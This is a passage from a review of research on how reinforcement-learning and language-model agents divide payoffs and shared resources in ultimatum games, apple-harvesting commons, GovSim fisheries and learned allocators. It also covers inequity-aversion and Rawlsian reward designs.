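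In their 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues describe a different spatial model by Wu, Shen, Wang and Wan (2025). Agents on a two-dimensional grid learn whether to raise, lower or keep their current offer and threshold. Two sensitivity factors control the size of these adjustments, and fairness increases when the factors are out of balance. The Q-learners reached fairer outcomes than agents who imitated others, and were again generally fairest with a small learning rate and a large discount factor. The pattern therefore does not depend on agents choosing from three fixed offers, though repeated contact between neighbours may still contribute to it.

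Refusal also matters when a group responds to an offer. In a multiplayer ultimatum game studied by Pacheco and others, reinforcement learners made proposals to groups, and a proposal succeeded only if enough members accepted it. Requiring more members to accept led to fairer proposals.

### Is half special?

With only three options, an agent that rejects 0.3 has to demand at least half, because it cannot ask for 0.35 or 0.4, which might be easier to get. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that real offers are continuous and suggest modeling them with deep reinforcement learning.

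Giving agents few options doesn't always favour equal shares. *Accuracy in strategy imitations promotes the evolution of fairness* (2012) examined agents who imitated their neighbours on a grid and varied the number of possible offers and thresholds. Fair offers evolved only when there were many options. With few, the two strategies closest to the standard rational prediction survived together. Because the number of options can affect the result in either direction, its effect on Q-learners has to be tested separately.

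Q-learners with more options have divided profits in a related setting. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025) simulated two firms that repeatedly chose one of 16 output levels and remembered each other's last choice. The price falls as total output rises, so the firms earn more together if both limit output, but each has an incentive to produce more. Firms with equal costs earned about 1,275 in total, close to the maximum of 1,296 and well above the 1,152 they would earn in the one-round Nash equilibrium.

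When their costs differed, the firms divided profits roughly in proportion to what each could secure if its rival produced as much as possible. For example, with costs of 10 and 28 per unit, the firms could secure 324 and 81, so under this rule the low-cost firm would earn four times as much. The firms did not move towards equal profits, and an equal split fitted the results worse as the difference in costs grew. The results are averages over 1,000 runs, so they do not show how evenly the firms shared profits in any single run.

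Martin and colleagues also removed the agents' memory, and profits fell to near the one-round Nash level at every degree of inequality. Q-learners needed information about the last round to sustain higher profits in this market and more equal splits in the ultimatum game. But the market results give no reason to expect an equal split when one side has a stronger position.

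## How do learning agents share a resource that can run out?

In the games described so far, agents get a new pie to divide every round, whatever happened to the last one. With a common-pool resource, what agents take now determines how much they can divide later. A group can divide a depleted pool equally, and one agent can keep part of a pool healthy by excluding everyone else, so fairness and the pool's survival need separate measures.

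### Apples that grow near other apples

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents move around a grid and collect apples. After an agent picks an apple, another may grow in the same place, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares.

| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
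|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

Ten empty sites near one remaining apple would together produce a new apple about every ten steps. With five apples nearby, they would produce about one per step. Once an agent picks the last apple in an area, nothing grows there until the game restarts, which happens every 1,000 steps.

Each agent can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change anyone's score, but the target loses harvesting time, and the shooter loses some while chasing and aiming.

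The agents are independent deep Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.99. Each sees only the area around it and is rewarded only for the apples it collects. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest almost optimally without running out of apples, so these agents can learn to hold back when they get all the benefit from doing so.

Perolat and colleagues describe a group by four measures. Efficiency reflects the total harvest. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their apples, which is low if they strip the map early. Peace is the average number of agents not in time-out. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For N agents with total rewards R_i, it is

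$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}$$

If four agents earn 10 each, all the differences are zero and equality is 1. If one earns 40 and three earn nothing, the double sum counts each of the three differences of 40 twice, giving 240. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 40 = 320, so equality is 1 − 240/320 = 0.25. The lowest possible value is 1/N, or about 0.08 for twelve agents, so scores from groups of different sizes are not quite comparable. Like Freeborn's fairness score, the index does not depend on the size of the total.

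### Plenty, collapse and recovery

At first the agents moved at random and picked apples when they came across them. The apples stayed plentiful, and the total harvest was close to its peak. The agents learned to head for dense patches and to stop using the beam, which did not yet benefit them.

From about episode 900, the agents all harvested so well that they stripped the map by about step 500 of an episode. This left every agent worse off, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted randomly.

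The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500. When apples were very scarce, agents learned that removing a rival left more for themselves, and they gradually began to do so when apples were more abundant too. Peace declined, while efficiency and sustainability eventually rose to slightly above their original levels.

The beam worked by reducing the number of agents harvesting at once. If each of twelve agents is hit ten times in an episode, each is absent for 250 of the 1,000 steps, so on average only nine are harvesting. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents frequently exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

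A single learner gains much less from restraint than from removing a rival. An agent that leaves the last apple in a patch gives up a certain point now. If it were alone, it would collect everything that regrows, but in a group of twelve it can expect perhaps a twelfth, and only if no other agent takes the apple first. Removing a rival with the beam helps the agent within a few steps. The apples recovered as a side effect of these removals, but nothing in the game directed the beam at agents who overharvested, so this was not a norm.

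To examine the incentives to use the beam, Perolat and colleagues also mixed trained agents that used it with trained agents that did not, and measured what each kind earned in groups of different composition. After 3,000 episodes, those that used the beam earned more in every mixture, so the only Nash equilibrium was for everyone to use it. But the group did best when seven agents did not use it. Exclusion had eased one social dilemma but created another, in which agents fought more than was good for the group.

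Later work suggests that conflict does not always lead to recovery. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained ten deep Q-learners in a similar game where agents could remove each other with a beam. Their average harvest peaked near 67, then fell to about 50 and did not recover during the training shown, even though they spent more time removing each other than agents did in Wu's other conditions.

Group size also matters. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) reports that groups of two to four harvesters kept good outcomes in all five training runs, while larger groups overharvested. Whoever picks an apple gets all of it, but everyone shares the loss of future growth. The picker bears about half of that loss in a group of two, but only about a tenth in a group of ten.

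### Territory

An agent that can keep others away has a reason to conserve the resource. To test whether agents would learn this, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent learned to patrol a small part of the map, drive others out and harvest sustainably there. It earned more than the other eleven, which wandered over the rest of the map and depleted the resource there.

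They then gave all twelve agents the beam and varied the walls. Some maps had regions with a single entrance, which an agent could easily guard. Another map had two more entrances to each region, and another had no interior walls. The agents' harvests were more unequal on maps where it was easier to keep others out.

On the maps with single entrances, the first agent to learn how to hold a region could take most of the harvest for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded if the regions were equally productive, but the others never caught up if one region had denser apples, which also regrew faster. Learning first brought no such advantage on the maps with more entrances or no walls. This resembles the early luck that shaped Freeborn's bargaining pairs, except that here the first agent could use its lead to stop others from learning to compete.

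Perolat and colleagues point out that people also divide commons into territories, in lobster fisheries and in laboratory games much like this one. Human groups can agree on the boundaries, but these agents could only enforce them.

### Turning exclusion into a sanction

Wu's other agents learned to use the beam more selectively. They assigned reputations to the agents they could see. An agent's reputation fell when it took one of the last two apples in view or fired at an agent in good standing, and rose when it left one of those apples alone. Wu rewarded agents for their own reputation as well as for apples, whereas other researchers have given harvesters inequity aversion.

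Average harvests rose above 110, more than double the baseline. When agents shared opinions with the whole population, they harvested and conserved the most, but equality fell below the baseline. Wu suggests that an agent with a bad reputation then became a target for everyone and had little chance to recover. Agents who shared opinions only with others within five squares kept most of the gain without becoming less equal.

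These agents come closer to having a norm, since overharvesting now makes retaliation more likely. But Wu wrote the rules for judging behaviour, and the agents learned to follow and enforce them. They had a strong incentive to do so, because a perfect reputation was worth as much in each step as picking an apple.

### A lake with an obvious equal share

The apple game has no natural quota. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simpler commons called GovSim, originally for language models. In its fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches at the same time, and the remaining fish then double, up to the limit. The group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons per agent. If everyone catches as much as possible, each gets about 20 tons in the first month and nothing afterwards.

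Self-interested agents could sustain the equal quota. Suppose each takes 10 tons when the lake is full and asks for 50 whenever it is not. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that keeps to this rule gets a discounted total of 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 tons. An agent that asks for 50 while the lake is full gets 50, but only 10 tons remain. These grow to 20, everyone asks for 50, and the agent can expect 4 more. Its total is 50 + 0.9 × 4 = 53.6 tons, so it does better by keeping to the rule. This holds at any discount factor above about 0.81. It is also an equilibrium for every agent to always ask for 50, because one agent's restraint cannot save a lake that the other four are emptying.

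*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) tests which of these outcomes Q-learners reach. Some agents learned from their own catch and others from the group's average catch. A third kind used a new rule, also called Kant-Q, and updated their Q-tables only when all agents had just chosen the same catch, so they learned how good each catch would be if everyone took it.

| Learners | Months survived, out of 12 | Catch per agent, in tons | Equality |
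|---|---|---|---|
| Own catch | 1 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Group's average catch, 10% exploration | 12 | 113 | 0.70 |
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 | 120 | 1.00 |

The agents that cared only about their own catch depleted the lake and divided the last of the fish almost equally. The agents that cared about the group preserved the lake but shared the catch less equally, because a team reward depends only on the total catch. Ranking the two groups by equality alone would wrongly favor the agents that depleted the lake.

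Exploration probably helps explain why the self-interested agents never found the quota. Half of their moves during training were random, and a random request averaged 21 tons. Five such requests add up to more than the whole lake holds, so an agent that held back was rarely rewarded for it.

Kant-Q agents reach equal shares because their rule evaluates only equal divisions. The successful version also relied on a shared random seed, which made the agents always try the same catch at the same time. When they explored independently, they rarely chose the same catch, learned little and sustained the lake for only 5.4 months on average. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the agents neither detect nor punish a partner that always defects.

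### Language models as fishers

In Piatti and colleagues' own experiments, the agents were language models that could talk after seeing each other's catches. They shared the fishery, a pasture or a river that factories polluted, with the same growth rule in each. GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models tested in 2024, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs. Many of the others exhausted it in the first month, again with fairly equal shares. Claude 3 Haiku exhausted it in the first month in every run, with an average equality of 0.91.

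Talking reduced overuse by 21 per cent, mainly because the agents used it to negotiate. Asking the models to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way made the resource last significantly longer. Kant-Q builds the same reasoning into its learning rule.

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether an established pattern of fishing would last after a newcomer arrived. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The survival rate dropped from 53 to 33 per cent and equality from 0.94 to 0.72. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first but cut back after the others talked to it.

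Models can also find the equal quota without discussing it. In a worked example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), which prompts agents to reason about whether their roles and tasks overlap, all five fishers independently chose 10 tons. When agents are identical and the limit is known, dividing the sustainable catch equally is an easy solution to find, much like asking for half in the demand game. Yet in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), groups of language models overdrew a shared reserve, although self-interested, non-cooperative play would have sustained it under the study's standard settings.

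### When one agent has more power

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) examstudied harvesters who were not equals. Four language-model agents shared a pool of 120 dollars that doubled after each harvest, up to its limit. Taking 3 dollars earned an agent 1 dollar but reduced every agent's payoff from the remaining pool by 75 cents. The taker therefore gained a net 25 cents in that round, while the group as a whole lost 2 dollars.

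When the agents had equal powers, five of the six models in the main comparison preserved the pool in every run and earned nearly equal payoffs. GPT-4o also succeeded every time, although it had failed in nearly half of the GovSim runs. This game may therefore be easier than GovSim, so the results don't necessarily show that newer models are better at sharing.

Borah then made one agent a boss, who chose last after seeing what the others took, or a king, who could also take everything that remained. Across eleven models, the survival rate fell by 34.5 per cent with a boss, 72.7 per cent with a king, and 87.3 per cent with a king who could also lie about the size of the pool. Equality fell by 4.3, 14.6 and 28.6 per cent respectively. When GPT-5 played both the king and the other agents, the pool never survived all 12 rounds, though GPT-4o preserved it every time when the king could not lie.

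The king and the one agent with a beam in the apple game both had more power than the others, and both kinds of power produced inequality. But the agent with the beam used its power to conserve apples, and it could keep others away from the ones it left. A king cannot stop the peasants from harvesting in the next round, so it cannot be sure of benefiting from what it leaves.

### Voting on who has to leave

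In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five language-model agents shared a GovSim fishery in which each needed 7 tons a month. They could propose rules as short programs, including catch limits, transfers and the exile of other agents, and enact them by majority vote.

When the lake could supply 50 tons a month, letting agents make laws raised the share of runs without starvation from 52.5 to 75 per cent. This result is tentative because it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. In a harsher version, the sustainable catch was 28 tons, enough for only four agents, and the share rose only from 0 to 2.5 per cent.

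The agents often proposed exile but rarely approved it. Laws whose preview named the agent who would have to leave made up 16.9 per cent of proposals across the main experiments, and only 1.6 per cent of these laws passed. In a separate test, Rehm showed voters different versions of the same law. It won 8 per cent of votes when the preview named someone who would leave at once, and 55 per cent when the removal would come only in a later crisis.

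In the harsh version, extended reasoning and a shared reserve of 100 units each raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent. With extended reasoning, every successful group had reduced its membership. With the reserve, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members by redistributing the units. The apple harvesters could remove a rival without anyone's consent, so exclusion spread easily among them. The groups sharing the lake had to vote on exclusion, and most rejected it even though the lake couldn't feed everyone.

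### Rules set by a learned allocator

An outside allocator can control access without relying on agents to exclude each other. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained such an allocator and tested it on people in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. In each round, it divided resources from a pool of up to 200 units among four players. Each player kept some and returned the rest, which grew by 40 per cent before being added back to the pool.

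If a player returns 10 units while the pool is below its limit, the pool grows by 14 units. If the allocator then divides everything equally, the player gets back only 3.5 of those units, so they do better by returning nothing. If the allocator instead gives each player a share proportional to what they last returned, the player gets back all 14. But under this rule, a player who returns nothing even once gets nothing in the next round, so they have nothing to give and can never rejoin.

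In the first experiment, 40 groups played for 40 rounds under each rule. A mixed rule gave equal weight to equal and proportional shares.

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | Approximate equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | 0.9 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Learned allocator | 65% | 36% | 0.8 |

The equal rule again scored well on equality, partly because nobody earned much under it. Players kept about 150 per cent more in total under the learned allocator than under the proportional rule, which was the best of the alternatives.

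Koster and colleagues trained the allocator on simulated players that imitated human behaviour, and rewarded it only for the players' total earnings. It nevertheless learned to share more equally when the pool was full, and to favour players who returned more when resources were scarce. When a player returned nothing, it typically excluded them for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. Bringing them back served its goal, because a player without resources cannot contribute.

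They then wrote a simple rule that imitated this behaviour. With R units in the pool, the rule gives equal sharing a weight of (R/200)²² and proportional sharing the remaining weight. The weight on equal sharing is 1 when the pool is full, about 0.32 at 190 units and below 0.01 at 150. In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the learned allocator, and their earnings were more equal. Players later earned more under a retrained allocator than under the rule, but their earnings were again less equal.

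Players preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer. However, they had read how that rule worked, but were told only the goal of the learned allocator. Some of their preference may therefore reflect the explanation rather than how the rule divided the resource.

Both the allocator and the apple harvesters relied on temporarily excluding others, but with different effects. The allocator excluded players for failing to contribute and had a reason to bring them back, while a harvester with a beam gained from keeping rivals out whatever they had done. The allocator could be more selective because it controlled the whole pool. In many real commons nobody has that control, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their players, unlike users of a fishery, could not draw freely from the pool.

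*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) studied allocation across many overlapping pools. Each of the 50 simulated agents belonged to its own pool and its neighbours' pools, and tended to copy neighbours who earned more. Agents with too few resources could not contribute. Equal sharing again led to collapse. Proportional sharing kept about half of the agents cooperating, but the equality score was only about 0.35. On networks with a few highly connected agents, a learned allocator achieved nearly full cooperation and an equality score of about 0.7 over 200 steps.

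All eight of this allocator's training runs failed without guidance, but seven of eight succeeded when it began by imitating hand-written rules, including the one from Koster and colleagues. It also became less reliable over 20,000 steps on new networks, with cooperation declining and inequality rising on two of the four network types.

A simpler rule extracted from its behaviour performed better on all four. In pools centred on poorly connected agents, the rule sometimes let those agents keep more. It mostly rewarded contributions in pools centred on moderately connected agents, and it divided pools centred on highly connected agents more equally when resources were plentiful. The remaining inequality was almost the same as when everyone cooperated and each pool was divided equally, so it came mainly from some agents belonging to more pools than others.

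## Does a built-in dislike of inequality make outcomes fairer?

An allocator can share out a resource among agents that maximize only their own rewards, but only if it controls the whole pool. Researchers have also tried adding a penalty for inequality to each agent's reward. This often changes how the resource is divided, though some groups with the penalty end up with equal but low payoffs.

### Envy and guilt

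The two-agent formula for inequity aversion given earlier is a special case of one that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. If N agents earn r₁ to r_N, agent i values the result at

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{a}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,\,0) - \frac{b}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,\,0)$$

Researchers often call the weight on being behind (a) envy and the weight on being ahead (b) guilt. Suppose three agents earn 10, 6 and 2, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.3. Each weight is divided by two, the number of other agents. The richest agent is ahead by 4 and 8, so its utility is 10 − 0.15 × 12 = 8.2. The middle agent's utility is 6 − 0.3 × 4 − 0.15 × 4 = 4.2. The poorest is behind by 8 and 4, so its utility is 2 − 0.3 × 12 = −1.6, and it would prefer everyone to get nothing, which would give it a utility of 0.

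The same arithmetic explains refusals in the ultimatum game. A responder offered a share x of the pie values it at x − a(1 − 2x), which is negative when x is below a/(1 + 2a). With a = 0.6, it refuses anything under 27 per cent. A proposer with b above one half offers half regardless of the responder's a, while one with a lower b offers the least that the responder will accept. Such a proposer would offer 40 per cent, about the human average, only if the responder had a = 2.

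An early test, *Artificial agents learning human fairness* (de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008), gave this utility to agents that could demand any part of 100 points. Each learner kept a bell curve of possible demands, compared the utility of the average demand with that of a random one, and shifted the curve towards whichever did better. In the two-player ultimatum game only the proposer learned, and the responder followed a fixed rule. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs with a = 0.6.

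| Game | b | Can agents refuse a bad deal? | Average shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 0.7 | No | 50.1 and 49.9 |
| Ultimatum | 0.3 | No | 100 and 0 |
| Ultimatum | 0.3 | Yes | 72.3 and 27.7 |
| Demand | 0.3 | Yes | 48.2 and 48.2 |

The ultimatum results match the formula's predictions, so they mainly confirm that the learning rule can find the best offer. With three players, envy protected the last player only from offers below about 16 points, which it would have refused. The first two players took 41 points each and left it 18.

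In the demand game, by contrast, any split that gives both players at least 27 satisfies the formula. The agents started from equal shares, but de Jong and colleagues report that other workable starting points made no significant difference. The power to refuse contributed little, because a greedy demand already left everyone with nothing. Without that power, groups of three to ten still kept to compatible demands in at least 93 per cent of runs, with nearly equal shares on average.

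### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

To avoid penalising agents for taking turns, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, applied the formula to fading running totals, as *Fairness over Equality* later did:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is another parameter that controls the fading. If γλ = 0.9 and two agents take turns eating one apple per step, their running totals settle at about 5.3 and 4.7. The gap is about half an apple, whereas it would always be one apple if single steps were compared. Each agent could see everyone's running total.

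Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five deep reinforcement learners in two games. Harvest resembles the apple game of Perolat and colleagues, except that the beam fines its target 50 points and the agent using it loses 1. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if agents clear waste from a separate body of water. An agent has to leave the apples to clean, but its work benefits everyone in the field. Agents without inequity aversion did not cooperate well in either game.

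| Game | Guilt (being ahead) | Envy (being behind) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement, if most of the group has it | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement when all five have it | Large improvement, even if only one of the five has it |

In Cleanup, an agent that eats while others clean collects more reward than they do and receives a guilt penalty for it. The quickest way to reduce the penalty is to clean, because the others then have more to eat. In the successful groups, two of the five agents cleaned a lot. Guilt is a less useful signal in Harvest, where the harm from picking an apple depends on exactly how the other apples are arranged.

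Envy affects behavior through fines, because an envious agent gains by fining those who are ahead. In Harvest, the agents who are ahead are often picking too many apples, so they learn to hold back. The apples survive, but the group loses much of its reward to fines. In Cleanup, fining an agent for eating doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

A simplified calculation by Hughes and colleagues helps explain why guilt deters defection only when enough others cooperate. Suppose defecting earns d in the short term and cooperating earns a smaller amount, c. If a fraction f of a large group cooperates, a guilty defector values its result at d − b(d − c)f, where b is the weight on guilt. This is less than c only if bf is above 1, so with b = 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating. The weights in the actual games are on a different scale because they multiply running totals. Hughes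 and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are easy to exploit.

They also tried the two preferences in small games with buttons. Guilty agents gave away some of their own apples. Envious agents that started with half as many apples as their partner pressed a button that removed the partner's remaining apples, and gained none themselves. Both actions reduce inequality, but only giving apples away makes the poorer agent better off.

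A group can also reach a large total while dividing the work unequally. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, a 2026 paper on agents that do not observe each other's rewards, describes a Cleanup group that had split into eaters and cleaners. With one of the paper's methods, each of the five agents took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning, but the total was about 12 per cent lower than with a competing method. Inequity aversion in the reward collapsed when agents could see only part of the map. The version by Hughes and colleagues avoids this problem by giving every agent information that it might not have in practice.

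### Helping whoever has least

An agent can be designed to help the worst-off without a built-in dislike of others' wealth. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) introduces such agents, called RAWL-E after the philosopher John Rawls. Four agents gather berries, which they can eat or throw to one another. In one version, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others.

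A RAWL-E agent gains 0.4 when its action raises the lowest well-being in the group, and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't. Well-being measures how long an agent could survive on its health and berries. To keep the comparison fair, Woodgate and colleagues lowered the RAWL-E agents' rewards for finding and eating berries from 1 to 0.8. Both kinds of agent earn 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent.

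| Allotment game | Ordinary learners | RAWL-E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |

The group became more equal and better off in total, although the difference in berries eaten was not statistically significant. In the example with earnings of 10, 6 and 2, destroying 4 of the richest agent's points would raise the poorest agent's Fehr-Schmidt utility by 1.2. A RAWL-E agent would get no bonus for destroying them, because the lowest payoff would still be 2.

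Woodgate and colleagues call a habit, such as throwing berries to a needy neighbour, a norm once 90 per cent of agents share it. But nobody punishes an agent that keeps its berries, so the habit depends on the added reward.

### Groups with mixed or uncertain preferences

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target for dividing reward between itself and others. The target is an angle, calculated as the arctangent of the ratio of the others' average reward to the agent's own. A target of 0° means all the reward goes to the agent, 45° means equal shares, and 90° means all of it goes to others. The agent loses reward in proportion to the difference between the actual angle and its target.

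The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, drawing groups of five from them to play versions of Harvest and Cleanup. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average.

| Targets | Harvest total | Harvest equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
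| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents with a built-in preference for equal shares achieved them in Harvest, but collected only slightly more than selfish agents. In Cleanup they earned almost nothing. The angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, so a group can meet its target angle just as well with few apples as with many.

The populations of pure altruists earned much more, but their rewards were very unequal. Every agent had a built-in preference for the others to get the reward, but some agents had to eat the apples. Most worked for the group, while a few specialised in eating, against that preference. Populations with varied targets largely avoided this split. In the two that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher targets cleaned more in Cleanup and more often spared the last apple of a patch in Harvest.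 Rewards can therefore be fairly equal even when agents do unequal amounts of work.

Preferences can also have an effect after the designer removes them. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) had agents share random amounts of their reward during training, with partners that changed each episode. Each agent received only a noisy description of who was sharing with whom, so it had to judge from behaviour whether another agent was a friend. Baker then tested the agents with purely selfish rewards.

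In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, these agents cooperated with copies of themselves but defected more often against an agent that always defected than against one that always cooperated. When all agents received the same noisy description, they learned to defect. In Harvest and Cleanup, the training raised total reward about as high as earlier methods had, and the uncertainty made no difference.

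Baker also tested three agents in a simulated world with enough food for two. Agents trained selfishly died often, with deaths spread fairly evenly among them. Agents trained with random preferences, all of them prosocial, died less often and earned more on average, but up to 90 per cent of the deaths fell on a single agent. Two agents had learned to work together to keep the third away from the food.

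### When fairer agents accept less

All these designs combine material reward and social preference in one number before the agent learns from it. Zhang and colleagues, in their September 2026 study of the ultimatum game, gave each Q-learner two separate tables. One learns from the agent's payoff. The other learns from a fairness reward, which is r whenever the two players' payoffs are equal and zero otherwise. The agent chooses the move with the highest combined value:

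$$\hat Q = (1-\omega)\,Q_{\text{payoff}} + \omega\,Q_{\text{fairness}}$$

The weight ω ranges from 0 (only payoff counts) to 1 (only equality counts). The game is otherwise the fixed-role one described earlier, with offers and thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. Raising ω or r increases the share of offers that are half from about 85 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, but the responders' thresholds change less straightforwardly. The table shows typical play at r = 0.2, except for the last row, which holds for any positive r.

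| ω | Proposers | Responders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Mostly offer half, sometimes 0.3 | Mostly demand half, sometimes accept 0.3 |
| 0.5 | Offer half | Accept 0.3 more often than they demand half |
| 0.8 | Offer half | Mostly demand half, sometimes accept 0.3 |
| Close to 1 | Offer half | Choose all three thresholds about equally often |

When ω is small, a responder needs a strict threshold, because a proposer that learns the responder will accept 0.3 tends to lower its offer. When ω is above about 0.3, proposers keep offering half even to a lenient responder, because they would lose the fairness reward if they offered an unequal split. The threshold then matters only when a proposer offers 0.3 by accident, which happens about once in 300 rounds with a 1 per cent exploration rate and three possible offers.

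The responder's best reaction to such an accident depends on ω. If it accepts, it gets a payoff of 0.3 and no fairness reward, which is worth 0.3(1 − ω). If it refuses, both players get nothing, but their payoffs are equal, so the refusal earns the fairness reward and is worth ωr. With r = 0.2 and ω = 0.5, accepting is worth 0.15 and refusing 0.10. With ω = 0.8, accepting is worth 0.06 and refusing 0.16. The two are equal at

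$$\omega = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + r}$$

which is 0.6 when r = 0.2. This rough calculation fits the table, and it also fits the finding that the changes come at a lower ω when r is larger.

Zhang and colleagues call the lenient responders "forgiving". Their leniency doesn't make the outcome less fair, since the two players earn the same at ω = 0.5. Proposers offer half while responders would accept 0.3, which resembles the gap between what people offer and what they would accept, though the comparison is loose because there are only three options.

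The result in the last row of the table depends on counting a failed deal as fair. When only equality matters, a responder does equally well by accepting half or by demanding 0.8 and leaving both players with nothing. If a third of responders demand 0.8, a third of equal offers fail, but the fairness score is still perfect.

### Does the preference assume the answer?

Giving agents a dislike of inequality and then finding equal shares can look circular. In the experiments of de Jong and colleagues, the objection fits the proposer with b = 0.7, whose offer of half follows directly from the formula. In the published NeurIPS (2018) reviews of the work by Hughes and colleagues, one reviewer asked what such agents were for. A designer who controls every agent could simply reward them for the group's total, and agents outside the designer's control could exploit agents that dislike having more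 than others.

Hughes and colleagues answer that rewarding the total would assume away their question of how individual tendencies lead a group to cooperate. They take inequity aversion from research on people and test how it affects learning agents.

One of their experiments supports this reply, because delaying the penalty for inequality removed its benefit. If a taste for equality were enough, a late penalty should still have helped. The preference seems to work largely because it penalizes overharvesting at once, long before the apples run out. Their formula doesn't imply this result. A second reviewer objected that success in a few selected games did not show that inequity aversion helps in general, and the poor totals of McKee and colleagues' 45° populations in Cleanup support that objection.

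To show that a preference causes equal shares, a study also needs a setting where selfish agents do not reach them. Zhang and colleagues provide one by having the proposer remember only its own last offer, which leads payoff-driven agents to settle on 0.3. If the responder also has a fairness table, both agents move to half as the responder's fairness reward and its weight increase. The proposer has no preference for equality, but it learns to make equal offers because the responder has one.

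### Could the preference spread by itself?

If inequity aversion reduced an agent's own earnings, selection should remove it. Torsell tested this in a population where preferences guide behaviour but only material payoff determines how many offspring an agent has. Selfish agents value only their own share, while inequity-averse agents subtract from theirs a quarter of the gap between the two shares, whichever player is ahead. Each agent plays 50 rounds of a demand game in its lifetime, all with one random partner, demanding 2.5, 5 or 7.5 out of 10 each round. It starts with random expectations and learns by fictitious play, replying to the partner's past demands.

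The table gives the row agent's average lifetime earnings. Equal shares in every round would bring 250.

| | Selfish partner | Inequity-averse partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 228 | 223 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 236 | 234 |

Inequity-averse agents earn more against either kind of partner. If types with higher earnings grow faster, inequity-averse agents therefore take over a very large population from any starting share above zero. In simulations with 200 agents, they took over in 990 of 1,000 runs, and the other ten runs started with very few inequity-averse agents.

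This result depends on learning, because the equilibria alone give neither type an advantage. With this strength of aversion, every pairing has the same three equilibria, one equal and two unequal. The types differ in how they reach an equilibrium. Suppose an agent expects its partner to demand either 5 or 7.5. A selfish agent gives in and asks for 2.5 once it puts the probability of the high demand above 50 per cent. An inequity-averse agent holds out until that probability reaches about 71 per cent, because getting less than its partner lowers its utility.

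In mixed pairs, the inequity-averse agent ended up with the larger share in 7.2 per cent of runs and the selfish agent in 2.1 per cent. Nearly all the other runs ended in equal shares. Pairs of inequity-averse agents ended with equal shares in 95 per cent of runs, compared with 82 per cent for pairs of selfish agents. They also wasted less, reaching an equilibrium after 2.8 rounds on average, compared with 6.1 for the selfish pairs.

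Earlier models predicted behaviour from equilibria rather than from learning. Torsell cites one by Kim and Lee (2023), in which inequity aversion evolved when players could recognise their partner's type but did not evolve reliably when they were uncertain about it. Torsell's agents do not need to know their partner's type.

The advantage depends on the game, however. It almost vanished when the demands were 4, 5 and 6. Both types averaged 222 against a selfish partner, and they averaged 223 and 222 against an inequity-averse one. Torsell also includes only two types of agent and notes that inequity aversion might be harmful in other games. Cleanup is probably one of them, because a guilty agent surrounded by selfish ones would clean while they ate. Selection by payoff would then probably remove the preference that the group needs.

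## How do agents learn to reciprocate instead of exploit?

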